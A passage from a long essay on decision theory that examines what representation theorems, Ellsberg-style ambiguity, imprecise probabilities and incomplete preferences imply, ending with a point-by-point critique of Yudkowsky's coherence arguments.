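The problem also arises for probabilities inferred from market prices. Suppose there are finitely many states, and anyone can buy or sell any amount of each asset at its current price. An *arbitrage*, or riskless profit, is a set of trades that never costs the trader money, today or later, and brings in money either today or in at least one state. According to the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, prices allow no arbitrage if and only if each state has a positive weight such that

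price of an asset = Σ (weight of state s) × (payoff in state s)

for every asset. Economists call these weights *state prices*, because each one is the price of a dollar payable only in that state.

Suppose a bond costs $1 and pays $1 next year whatever happens. A share costs $50 and will pay $30 if there is a slump and $90 if there is a boom. The weights must add up to 1 to match the bond's price. If the weight on a slump is w, the share's price then requires 30w + 90(1 − w) = 50, which gives weights of 2/3 on a slump and 1/3 on a boom. If the bond were the only asset, any two positive weights that add up to 1 would match its price.

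If the share cost $25, a trader could sell 25 bonds, buy a share with the money and be left with $5 in a slump or $65 in a boom. If it cost $30, selling 30 bonds to buy a share would leave the trader with nothing in a slump and $60 in a boom. This is still an arbitrage, even though the gain isn't certain, because the trader might make money and cannot lose any. Ruling out both kinds of arbitrage ensures that no state has a weight of zero.

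The theorem is easy to prove in one direction. If there are positive weights, then anything that never loses money and sometimes pays has a positive price, so nobody can get it for free. The proof of the other direction uses a separating hyperplane, as in section 5. The theorem is a dominance theorem, because an arbitrage dominates doing nothing. It assumes only that traders prefer more money to less and take any free money they see.

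But the weights reflect how much traders value an extra dollar in each state as well as their beliefs. An investor might consider a slump and a boom equally likely, but get 2 units of utility from an extra dollar in a slump and 1 unit in a boom. A dollar payable in a slump is then worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 to this investor, and a dollar payable in a boom is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Dividing each by the total of 1.5 gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3, just as in the market. The investor expects the share to pay $60 on average but will buy more only if the price is below $50, because the share pays least in a slump, when the investor needs money most. Someone who considered a slump twice as likely as a boom and valued every dollar equally would name the same price.

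The investor's utility function need not depend on the state. If the utility of having x dollars is √x, an extra dollar adds about 1/(2√x) to utility. An investor who will have $25,000 in a slump and $100,000 in a boom therefore values an extra dollar twice as much in a slump. An observer who correctly assumed that this investor's utility function is the same in both states would still infer the wrong probabilities without knowing about the investor's other wealth.

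Nau and McCardle (1991) call these weights risk-neutral probabilities and describe them as products of probability and marginal utility (the value of an extra dollar). They use the absence of arbitrage as a single standard of rationality for personal decisions, markets and games, and regard a person's probabilities and utilities as inseparable and to some extent indeterminate. On this view, an observer can measure only the product. According to Baccelli (2019), Nau later wrote that true probability makes sense only as a primitive notion revealed by people's unsubstantiated verbal reports.

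For many purposes the product is enough. Suppose a news report appears that is twice as likely before a slump as before a boom. An observer who treats 2/3 and 1/3 as ordinary probabilities will raise the odds of a slump from 2:1 to 4:1, and predict prices of 80 cents for a dollar paid only in a slump and 20 cents for a dollar paid only in a boom. The investor's actual odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, and since a dollar is worth twice as much to the investor in a slump, the investor arrives at the same prices. This works as long as the report doesn't change how much money is worth in either state. The product isn't enough for an observer who needs to know how likely a slump is, for example to plan unemployment benefits.

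### When the agent ranks propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that doesn't assume state-independent utility. His agent ranks propositions, such as "it will be sunny tomorrow", by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. States, acts and outcomes are all propositions, so the observer never has to ask about impossible combinations such as being a widower with a living wife. If A and B can't both be true, the value of "A or B" is

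V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory in the 1960s. If preferences satisfy his axioms, there are probabilities and values that obey the formula and rank the propositions as the agent does. But usually the preferences don't determine the probabilities. Both pairs of columns here represent the same preferences about tomorrow's weather:

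| Proposition | Probability, version 1 | Value, version 1 | Probability, version 2 | Value, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.25 | 2 | 0.35 | 1.43 |
| Sunny or cloudy | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Cloudy | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sunny or rainy | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cloudy or rainy | 0.75 | −0.67 | 0.65 | −0.77 |
| Rainy | 0.25 | −2 | 0.15 | −3.33 |

The propositions are in the same order in both versions, with the same tie in the middle, but sun and rain are equally likely in version 1, and sun is more than twice as likely as rain in version 2. So the agent's preferences don't even determine which of two propositions it considers more likely. Savage's test, in which the agent chooses between winning a prize if it's sunny and winning the same prize if it rains, doesn't determine this either, because the prize may be worth more to the agent in one kind of weather.

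To get from version 1 to version 2, we multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + cV, where V is its value and c = 0.2, and divide its value by the same number. If we set the value of a proposition that is certain to be true at 0, this works for any c that keeps 1 + cV positive for every proposition. When V lies between −2 and 2, c can be anything between −0.5 and 0.5. If the agent's values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c has to be 0, and only one set of probabilities fits. Joyce instead proposed using the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely as data, along with its preferences.

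### Beliefs that are not probabilities

So far, every alternative description has used probabilities of some kind. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argues that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if the agent combines them with utilities in a different way. In his example, degrees of belief run from 1 to 10, and an event with probability p gets 9p + 1. If rain has probability 0.6 and dry weather 0.4, they get 6.4 and 4.6. These add up to 11, but the laws of probability would require them to add up to 10, the value for a certain event. If the agent subtracts 1 from each number before multiplying it by a utility, the weights become 5.4 and 3.6. These are nine times the original probabilities, so the agent ranks every act as before.

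Zynda's example undermines a common argument that rational people must have probabilities as their degrees of belief. According to the argument, rational preferences satisfy the axioms, and anyone whose preferences satisfy them has the probabilities that the theorem supplies. The second step doesn't follow, because the theorem shows only that one can represent the person as having those probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that one can also represent a cash machine as a bank teller. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. The theorem would still assign Holmes his old probabilities and utilities, although they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

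Many people would reply that the story makes no sense because a belief is, by definition, something that combines with desires to guide choices. On this view, if Moriarty's opinions have no effect on what Holmes does, they aren't Holmes's beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this reply and answer that it adds an assumption about the mind that isn't in the theorem.

If the assumption is an empirical claim, Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, which is hard to reconcile with expected utility. Beliefs are also linked to emotions that interfere with choice. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room rather than brush one off a desk. One could restrict the claim to people whose preferences satisfy the axioms, but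 they reply that psychologists have no evidence about such people.

If the assumption is only a definition, then everyone the theorem covers automatically maximises expected utility. Advising them to do so would be pointless, and most real people would have no degrees of belief at all. One could make the weaker claim that a rational person should choose *as if* maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg object that this says only that a person should satisfy the axioms, which the argument already assumed.

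Someone who defines belief by its role can avoid much of this by including more than choice in that role. David Lewis, for example, thought that we should also try to attribute to people the beliefs they ought to have, given their evidence. On this view, we would consider both Mr Smith's bets and his knowledge of the operation's success rate. If he knows that half of such operations succeed, that counts against the probability of 1/3 for his wife's death that his bets suggest. This seems a more sensible way to find out what somebody believes, but it relies on much more than the person's choices.

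Another reply is that Zynda's numbers describe the same beliefs on a different scale, as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures. A belief of 6.4, in an agent that subtracts 1 before multiplying, plays the same role as a belief of 0.6 in an agent that doesn't. Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses when two representations are different psychological models and when they are only notational variants. If these two are notational variants, Zynda's example doesn't threaten probabilities, but "degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability" becomes partly a statement about which scale to use.

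The philosopher David Christensen tried to repair the argument with the norm that if you are more confident of B than of A, you should prefer a prize that depends on B to the same prize depending on A. Meacham and Weisberg object that this constrains only the order of a person's degrees of belief. For example, replacing each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2 turns 0, 0.5 and 0.9 into −1, 0 and 8. The order is unchanged, so the new numbers satisfy Christensen's norm, but they break the laws of probability.

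Zynda accepts that only the features shared by all such representations are real. On his view, an agent may really consider rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. You would need almost no thought to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien would take longer, presumably because the two are much closer in likelihood. An order alone can't represent that difference, and it also gives no way to say that one person is more confident of something than another is.

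These objections are weaker if the agent ranks enough events. Suppose it considers all 100 tickets in a box equally likely to be drawn, rain exactly as likely as drawing one of 60 of them, and snow exactly as likely as drawing one of 5. Then, in a clear sense, it considers rain 12 times as likely as snow, and any rescaling that keeps the order preserves these comparisons. Two people who consider the tickets equally likely can compare their confidence in the same way. However, most people have no opinion about whether rain is as likely as drawing one of 60 tickets or one of 61.

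In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (2004), Richard Bradley complains that decision theorists rarely distinguish between measuring degrees of belief and justifying claims about what rational beliefs are like. Ramsey's calculation in section 6, which gave a probability of 0.25 for a train strike, is easiest to defend as a measurement. It assumes that the agent multiplies utilities by probabilities, just as a thermometer's scale relies on mercury expanding steadily with heat. If the agent does this, 0.25 may well be its degree of belief, but the calculation gives the agent no reason to make decisions that way.

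## When choices fit no single probability

Most of the methods so far look for a single probability that fits the agent's choices, but some common choices fit none. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described situations in which many reasonable people neither follow Savage's postulates nor want to. He argued that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities, even approximate ones, from their choices in these situations.

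### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and the agent makes two choices between bets on its colour. In the version on EconPort, a winning bet pays $100.

| Choice | Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Black | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Second | Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 |
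| Second | Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 |

According to Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, the most common intuition is to prefer red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. The agent knows the number of winning balls for both of these bets.

Let r, b and y be the agent's weights on the three colours. Preferring red to black means that r > b. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means that b + y > r + y, so b > r. No weights satisfy both. The proof doesn't use the number of red balls or the value of money. The contradiction remains even if $100 is worth more to the agent when the ball is red (section 7). In each choice the two bets pay the same on yellow, so any sum with one term for each state ranks red against black the same way both times. The two preferences violate the sure-thing principle.

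These preferences are common in the laboratory as well. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, say that experiments on Ellsberg's bets typically reveal behaviour that people interpret as *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of unknown odds. Their own experiments measured the strength of this dislike by looking for the stated chance of red at which people become indifferent between the bets. Someone who still bets on red when only 25 of the 90 balls are red dislikes unknown odds more than someone who stops betting on red at 29.

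Ellsberg thought the behaviour was deliberate and orderly, and said a simple rule could describe it. One rule that fits is the worst-case rule, which the investment manager used in section 4. It judges each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities. If the agent thinks there could be anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls, the lowest chance of winning is 30/90 for red and 0 for black, so the rule picks red. In the second choice, the lowest chance is 30/90 for "red or yellow" and 60/90 for "black or yellow", so it picks "black or yellow". A narrower range, such as 20 to 40 black balls, leads to the same choices.

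### Do these choices waste money?

Suppose both bets are on the same draw. The two popular bets together pay exactly $100, because red wins the first and any other colour wins the second. The two unpopular bets together pay the same. So a trader can give the agent the unpopular pair, then charge one cent to swap the ticket on black for a ticket on red and another cent to swap "red or yellow" for "black or yellow". The agent ends up with $99.98 instead of $100 whichever ball comes up, and we can show this without using probabilities.

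It does depend on what happens between the two swaps. Leaving out the pennies, the agent's tickets pay as follows:

| Tickets held | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black; red or yellow | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Red; red or yellow | $200 | 0 | $100 |
| Red; black or yellow | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The first swap replaces a certain $100 with a gamble whose expected payoff is $66.67 if all 60 unknown balls are black. An agent that follows the worst-case rule and values every dollar equally will refuse it. Starting with the other swap doesn't help the trader, because it leaves the agent with bets on black and on "black or yellow", which together have the same lowest expected payoff.

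So the argument requires the agent to prefer red to black whatever other tickets it holds. An agent that has a single probability and values every dollar equally would do so, but someone who dislikes unknown odds has a good reason not to, since two uncertain bets can cancel each other out. The trader could stop the bets from cancelling by using a separate draw for each, but then the tickets would no longer pay $100 in every state, and the loss wouldn't be certain.

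If the agent picks one bet from each pair and both bets are settled by the same draw, the popular choices guarantee it $100. None of the other three combinations dominates that combination.

### Raiffa's coin

The statistician Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 with an argument that uses a fair coin. The agent makes both choices before the coin is tossed. The first choice counts if the coin lands heads, and the second if it lands tails.

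| Plan | Red, heads | Red, tails | Black, heads | Black, tails | Yellow, heads | Yellow, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular choices | $100 | 0 | 0 | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Unpopular choices | 0 | $100 | $100 | 0 | 0 | $100 |

Both plans give an even chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball, so it seems the agent should be indifferent between them. Yet the agent prefers the popular bet if the coin lands heads and the popular bet if it lands tails, so it seems the agent should prefer the first plan.

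This argument relies on a stated chance for the coin, which must also be independent of the draw. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, the popular plan would win with probability 0.6 on red and 0.4 on black, and those probabilities would be reversed for the unpopular plan. An agent that pays a cent for the popular plan doesn't lose in every state, because it is $99.99 better off if the coin lands heads and the ball is red. As with the act (2, 2) in section 5, one plan dominates the other only after we average over the coin.

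The argument also assumes that the agent's preferences after the toss determine its preferences before it. Before the toss, each plan protects the agent against not knowing how many balls are black. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent loses that protection and has a plain bet on red or on black. An agent that dislikes unknown odds can therefore be indifferent between the plans beforehand and still prefer red to black afterwards. Anscombe and Aumann ruled this out by assuming that the order of the wheel and the race doesn't matter (section 6).

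The coin raises a harder problem in a version with two urns. The first contains 49 winning balls out of 100. The second contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and the agent may choose which colour wins. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may prefer the first urn to a bet on either colour from the second. But tossing a coin to choose the colour gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the mix of colours in the second urn, so in Wald's sense that plan dominates betting on the first urn.

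The worst-case rule also favours the coin plan if the agent compares whole plans, since that plan's lowest chance of winning is 50% rather than 49%. But if the coin then picks red, the agent holds an ordinary bet on red and would rather go back to the first urn if it still can.

### When the agent learns something

News about the ball can have the same effect. Suppose the agent holds the "black or yellow" ticket and then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent may swap its ticket for one on red at no charge.

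According to Chandler, the standard way to update a set of probabilities is to update each member separately. After hearing "not yellow", the agent's probability for red ranges from 1/3, if the urn has 60 black balls, to 1, if it has none. Its probability for black ranges from 0 to 2/3. Under the worst-case rule, the agent should now swap. Judged before the agent hears "not yellow", however, the swap turns a bet on "black or yellow", which has 60 winning balls, into a bet on "red or yellow", which may have only 30 winning balls.

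An agent that foresees this would rather not hear the announcement. If it values every dollar equally, its ticket is worth $66.67 to it without the news and $33.33 with it, so it would pay up to $33.33 to avoid the news. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, notes that some people find this willingness to pay to avoid relevant information counterintuitive. If listening and keeping the ticket counts as an available plan, it statewise dominates paying $30 for silence. The agent would deny that the plan is available, as the buyer of the lock did in section 3.

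The economists Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton made a general argument from such conflicts in their 1993 paper *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian*. Roughly, they assume that the agent's bets reveal which events it considers more likely, before and after any news, and that its preferences after the news agree with its earlier plans. It follows that a single probability represents the agent's judgements of likelihood.

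A defender of Ellsberg's choices can reply that the agent should evaluate whole plans, like the resolute agent in section 3. Such an agent keeps its ticket on black after learning that the ball isn't yellow, so it has no reason to pay to avoid being told. But its choice between red and black then depends on what its ticket would have paid if the ball were yellow, even though it knows the ball isn't yellow.

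Nehring (2016) accepts that existing theories of ambiguity aversion fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but doesn't conclude that the agent needs a single probability. He argues that an agent facing unknown odds should aim for robust choices, meaning ones that hold up under different views of those odds. What counts as robust depends on which options are available, so such an agent may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions. If we insist on those conditions, ambiguity aversion is at best a "semi-rational response".

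### Separate prices for buying and selling

An agent may also lack a single probability because it has no settled opinion. Elga describes a stranger who pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and more computation wouldn't help. The statistician Peter Walley, whom Elga quotes, thought that beliefs based on so little evidence should be indeterminate.

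In the betting framework of Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, an agent can have one price for buying and another for selling. It might pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the next object is toothpaste, sell such a ticket for 80 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between.

To see when such prices are safe, write xᵢ(s) for what ticket i pays in state s and bᵢ for the most the agent will pay for it. We only need buying prices, because selling a ticket for 80 cents is the same as taking on its payments and receiving 80 cents now. A trader can cause a sure loss if there are amounts λᵢ, none of them negative, such that

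Σ λᵢbᵢ > Σ λᵢxᵢ(s) in every state s.

With finitely many states and tickets, the trader can't do this if and only if at least one probability gives every ticket an expected payoff of at least its buying price. The proof is much like those in sections 4 and 5. Usually many probabilities meet this condition, and together they form the agent's set. For toothpaste, the set contains every probability from 0.1 to 0.8. De Finetti's theorem covers the special case where each ticket's buying and selling prices are equal.

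An agent can avoid a sure loss and still set its prices badly. Suppose it would pay 30 cents for a ticket on the red car, 20 cents for one on the blue car and only 40 cents for one on "red or blue". Probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25 for the two cars show that no sure loss is possible. But the agent is already willing to pay 50 cents for two tickets that together have the same payoff as the third, so its 40 cents is too low. Walley's stronger condition, coherence, requires each buying price to equal the lowest expected payoff over the whole set of probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson test this condition by allowing the sceptic one negative λ. Here the sceptic would use 1 for each single ticket and −1 for the combined one, which makes the valuations total 10 cents while the payoffs total zero in every state.

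These prices don't settle how the agent chooses. Offered the toothpaste ticket for 50 cents, an agent that follows the worst-case rule strictly prefers to keep its money. An agent with incomplete preferences might have no preference either way, and still have none if the price falls to 49 cents. Both can have the same buying and selling prices. Chandler sets out several rules for choosing with a set of probabilities, including these:

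| Rule | The agent may choose an option if |
|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | its lowest expected utility is at least as high as that of any alternative |
| E-admissibility | some single probability in the set makes it at least as good as every alternative |
| Maximality | for each alternative, some probability in the set makes it at least as good as that alternative |

The last two, maximality and E-admissibility, can permit different choices. Suppose the probability of state 1 ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and the manager chooses among the assets from section 4, which pay (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). The middle asset is at least as good as the first if that probability is at most 0.4, and at least as good as the third if it is at least 0.6. Maximality permits the middle asset because the range includes both kinds of probability, but E-admissibility doesn't, because no single probability makes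 the middle asset at least as good as both of the others.

All of this takes the utilities as given. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* drops completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms. The preferences are then represented by a set of state-dependent expected utilities, and the axioms guarantee only that at least one of these separates into a probability and a utility. Representing the preferences by a set of such pairs alone requires a stronger axiom of state-independence. So the difficulty described in section 7 affects sets of probabilities too.

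### Refusing two good bets

Elga thinks no satisfactory rule exists for agents without sharp probabilities. His argument relies on the two bets from section 1, which together guarantee $5. Suppose the agent's probability for H ranges from 10% to 80%. Under E-admissibility, it may refuse bet A, which has a negative expected gain at 80%, and then refuse bet B, which has a negative expected gain at 10%. It would then have turned down a certain $5 that it knew was on offer. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose own rule permits this, replied that an agent need not use the same probability for both decisions. Elga finds this implausible, but admits he has no further argument and can only ask readers to imagine someone who refuses both bets.

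Chandler points out that a ban on choosing dominated options is not enough to settle this, because the agent never chooses between taking both bets and refusing both. It first chooses whether to take A, and then whether to take B. Someone who condemns the two refusals has to apply the ban to plans.

Elga considers several rules that would prevent the two refusals. One is for the agent to use the midpoint of its range, here 45%, but it would then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. It is strange for evidence too vague to fix a probability to fix a price to the cent. In his errata, Elga adds an objection from the philosopher Sarah Moss that such an agent's bets may not fit any probability at all. If one of three candidates must win an election, and the agent's probability for each ranges from 0% to 100%, the three midpoints add up to 150%.

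Another suggestion is that refusing A narrows the agent's range to 60–80%, so it then takes B. But the agent would be changing its opinion without evidence. On this view, someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.

The agent could instead keep its opinion unchanged and plan to take B if it refuses A. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Refusing B has the same consequences for her whether or not she was offered A earlier, so he argues that refusing it can't be irrational in one case and rational in the other. If breaking a plan doesn't bother her, he sees no reason for a rule against it. He makes the same objection to the idea that each refusal is rational but refusing both isn't.

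Elga originally listed the worst-case rule among those that allow both refusals. In the errata he concedes that this was a mistake. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works out the lowest expected gains for a range of 10% to 80%:

| After the first decision | Take B | Refuse B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent took A | $5 | −$5 |
| Agent refused A | −$7.50 | 0 |

The agent knows that it will take B if and only if it takes A. Its decision about A is therefore a choice between $5 and nothing, so it takes both bets.

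Chandler proves that an agent following this rule takes at least one bet whatever its range. Let a be its lowest probability for H. If a is above 0.4, the lowest expected gain from B alone is 25a − 10, which is positive, so the agent takes B even after refusing A. If a is 0.4 or less, the lowest expected gain after refusing A is at most zero, while taking A guarantees at least $5, so the agent takes A. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs, trusts its memory, and expects to choose rationally and not to change its mind about H. Chandler also proves that even under these assumptions, E-admissibility and maximality allow the agent to refuse both bets.

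An agent following the worst-case rule would refuse B if it were the only bet on offer, but accepts it after taking A. Elga's complaint about Sally doesn't apply here because, as Mahtani notes, the two situations differ in a way that matters to this agent. B alone might have an expected loss of $7.50, whereas A and B together guarantee a gain of $5.

Mahtani objects instead that people with unsettled opinions can't predict their own bets. You might accept or refuse, on a whim, a bet that costs 45 cents and pays a dollar if it rains in London at midday on some distant date. She compares this to winning a jar of sweets by guessing whether it holds at least 150. You would give an answer, but a passing mood could have changed it. If you can't predict what you will do about B, the reasoning behind the table can't start. Mahtani therefore thinks a good rule must explain why such erratic bettors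 still don't refuse both bets. She finds the plan and sequence proposals better suited to this than the worst-case rule.

Her objection seems right about most people. It is weaker against an agent that actually follows the worst-case rule, because that agent can predict its own choices. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also defend agents with sets of probabilities. They argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that these agents can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

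### Remembering what one turned down

Incomplete preferences can lead to a dominated plan even if nothing is uncertain. The agent from section 3 can't compare a teaching job with an office job, whether or not the office job comes with a $100 bonus. Suppose it first has to accept or decline the office job with the bonus, and if it declines, it then chooses between teaching and the office job without the bonus. It has no preference against declining or against then choosing the office job. But if it does both, it ends up in the office job without the $100, even though it knew about both choices from the start.

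The agent's preferences allow this loss but don't force it. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley responds by adding a rule that the agent must never choose an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has declined the office job with the bonus may not take it without the bonus, so the agent becomes a teacher.

The rule would be unattractive if it sometimes made the agent act against its preferences. Thornley argues that it never does if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which choices are coming, and can predict how it will respond to them. Such an agent turns down an option X only if it can still reach something that isn't worse than X. Suppose the rule later forbids Y because Y is worse than X, and the agent has to take Z instead. If Z were worse than Y, it would also be worse than X by transitivity.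 The agent would then have turned down X to choose between two options worse than X, which it wouldn't have done.

The rule also handles Elga's bets if we apply it to plans. By refusing A, Sally turns down a certain $5, so she can't then refuse B and end up with nothing. She can take B, which isn't worse than $5 by her preferences, because its expected gain is $10 if H has a probability of 80%. Thornley's rule is therefore similar to the plan proposal, and Elga would presumably ask why Sally should care about what she turned down earlier. The natural answer is that remembering it leaves her no worse off by her own preferences and protects her from loss. Hammond would object too, since his consistency premise requires an agent to treat the rest of a decision tree as a new problem.

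Others doubt that incomplete preferences are harmless. Wentworth once saw nothing wrong with an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom, and so never trades either for the other. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell retract that view and claim that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy.

An agent that always keeps what it has can lose out. Suppose an employee can't compare pay with holidays. She is offered $300 in exchange for two days of holiday, and then three days of holiday in exchange for $200. Neither offer improves both her pay and her holidays, so she refuses each one. Together they would have given her an extra $100 and a day off. This is Elga's example again, with pay and holidays in place of the two states. If she knows that both offers are coming, Thornley's rule prevents the mistake, because after refusing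 the first offer she has to accept the second.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) gives formal proofs that such agents can avoid dominated plans. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and chooses any that was not previously dominated by another of them. This works even if strict preferences are not transitive, as long as no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference.

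Petersen distinguishes losses that an agent's preferences force on it from losses that they merely permit. Without uncertainty, an agent that looks only at its present choice avoids forced losses, but it has to plan to avoid permitted ones. He proves that his rule is enough for agents that work backwards from their last choice, even under uncertainty, whereas a standard rule that ignores what was dominated earlier is not. His rule is also enough for agents that pick an acceptable plan afresh at each step, provided the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. But his proofs assume that the agent has precise probabilities, so they don't cover the agents in Elga's argument.

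Petersen is interested in the question because Thornley's proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down depends on incomplete preferences. The proposal would fail if a rule like Petersen's gradually filled the gaps in those preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern and answers it with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. If options appear that the agent never imagined, its past refusals can settle some later comparisons. Petersen proves that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much this can happen, and that it doesn't happen if no new options appear.

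A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this only moves the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks its plan. That is fair for any one decision tree. If nothing is uncertain, every undominated plan is the best plan under some complete ranking, so an observer who sees the mule walk to the hay can't tell it from a mule that prefers hay. A second, separate choice may reveal the difference. If the mule walks to the water the next day, it might be indifferent between the two. But an indifferent mule would choose the hay if someone added an apple to it, while a mule that can't compare hay and water might still choose the water.

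## Judging what a given argument licenses

The four questions from section 1 can be turned into steps for checking an argument:

1. Draw a table with the plans as rows and the states as columns. If you can't fill in a cell without a percentage, the argument starts from stated chances. Words such as "fair" and "expected" also give them away.
2. Ask where the entries came from. Anyone can count dollars or apples, but somebody has to measure a utility. If they did so with lotteries, as in section 2, the stated chances came in one step earlier.
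3. Find the plan that is supposed to be better and compare the two rows column by column. Then check that the agent could really have followed it. It may require splitting an option, or sticking to a plan that the agent would later rather drop. If it requires a coin, give each side of the coin its own columns and compare again.
4. Look for an agent that never follows a dominated plan and still doesn't fit the conclusion. If you find one, the argument needs another premise. Thornley's rule (section 8) produces such an agent, and the missing premise is completeness.

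The steps also work on one-line summaries, such as those in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a reference page on the site for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay. Its summary of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires choices "over uncertain states of the world" to be "continuous in probabilities". The options must therefore be lotteries, although the first phrase sounds like a description of acts. The summary of Wald's theorem lists a "quantitative utility function" among the inputs, so the utilities can't come from that theorem.

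### Yudkowsky's essay, argument by argument

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* contains six demonstrations and an appeal to a theorem.

| Argument | Taken as given | Derived | Does the text prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza cycle | Three strict preferences, which the agent acts on at each offer; a penny matters | Preferences don't go in a circle | Yes for this cycle, but not that the agent can compare all options |
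| Hospital budget | A fixed budget, a number of lives for each option, and the aim of saving as many as possible | One price per life | No, and large options are an exception |
| Fruit trades | More of each fruit is better | Consistent exchange rates between fruits | Only in one example |
| Coin weights | Measured utilities, which the agent multiplies by weights | The weights add up to 1 | Yes, once the weights are assumed |
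| Bets | One price for buying and selling; every dollar is worth the same | Prices obey the laws of probability | Yes for two events of which exactly one must happen; by example for conditional bets |
| Allais switch | Chances of 50% and 90%; an agent that doesn't look ahead | Violating independence costs this agent money | Yes for this agent, but not for every agent that violates independence |
| Complete class theorem | Measured utilities, and what the agent would observe in each state | A prior that fits any undominated policy | No, the essay only cites it |

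Yudkowsky offers these only as intuitive arguments (section 1), so the gaps in the last column are a problem mainly for people who cite the essay as a proof.

The hospital example relies on probabilities. Robert, the administrator, can spend $10,000 on hygiene training that saves "an expected 100 lives", and somebody must have estimated the chances to calculate that number. Ranking the options by expected lives saved also treats a 1% chance of saving 100 lives as equal to saving one life for certain. If every option saved a definite number of lives, the argument would need no probabilities.

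Yudkowsky acknowledges that a single price per life requires options that are small compared with the budget. For example, suppose Robert has $10 million. One option costs $6 million and saves 12 lives, and two others each cost $5 million and save 9 lives. He saves the most lives, 18, by funding the two $5 million options. But he then pays about $556,000 per life after turning down an option at $500,000 per life, so no single price fits his choices.

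The fruit-trade argument has a similar gap. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. Yudkowsky claims that whenever no exchange rates fit someone's trades, some other strategy would have left them with more fruit. But suppose Alice stops after two trades, with 2 apples and 2 oranges. No exchange rate fits those trades, because she treated an orange as worth at least 4 apples in the first and at most 2 in the second.

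| Trades made | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 1 |
| Only 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| Only 1 orange for 2 apples | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

No other row has at least as much of both fruits as the last row. Alice's trades are dominated only if she could have made half of the first trade and skipped the second, which would have left her with 4 apples and 2 oranges.

Even when exchange rates exist, they don't determine the utilities that an agent multiplies by probabilities. Suppose Alice will always swap an orange for two apples or the reverse. Her trades fit a utility equal to her total fruit, counting an orange as two apples, but they also fit the square root of that total. Suppose she has no fruit, and someone offers her either 3 apples or a fair coin toss for 8 apples or nothing. Under the first utility function, the toss is worth 4 and the 3 apples are worth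 3, so she tosses. Under the second, the toss is worth about 1.41 and the apples about 1.73, so she takes the apples. We can't tell from trades without risk which function is hers, which is the ordinalists' problem from section 2.

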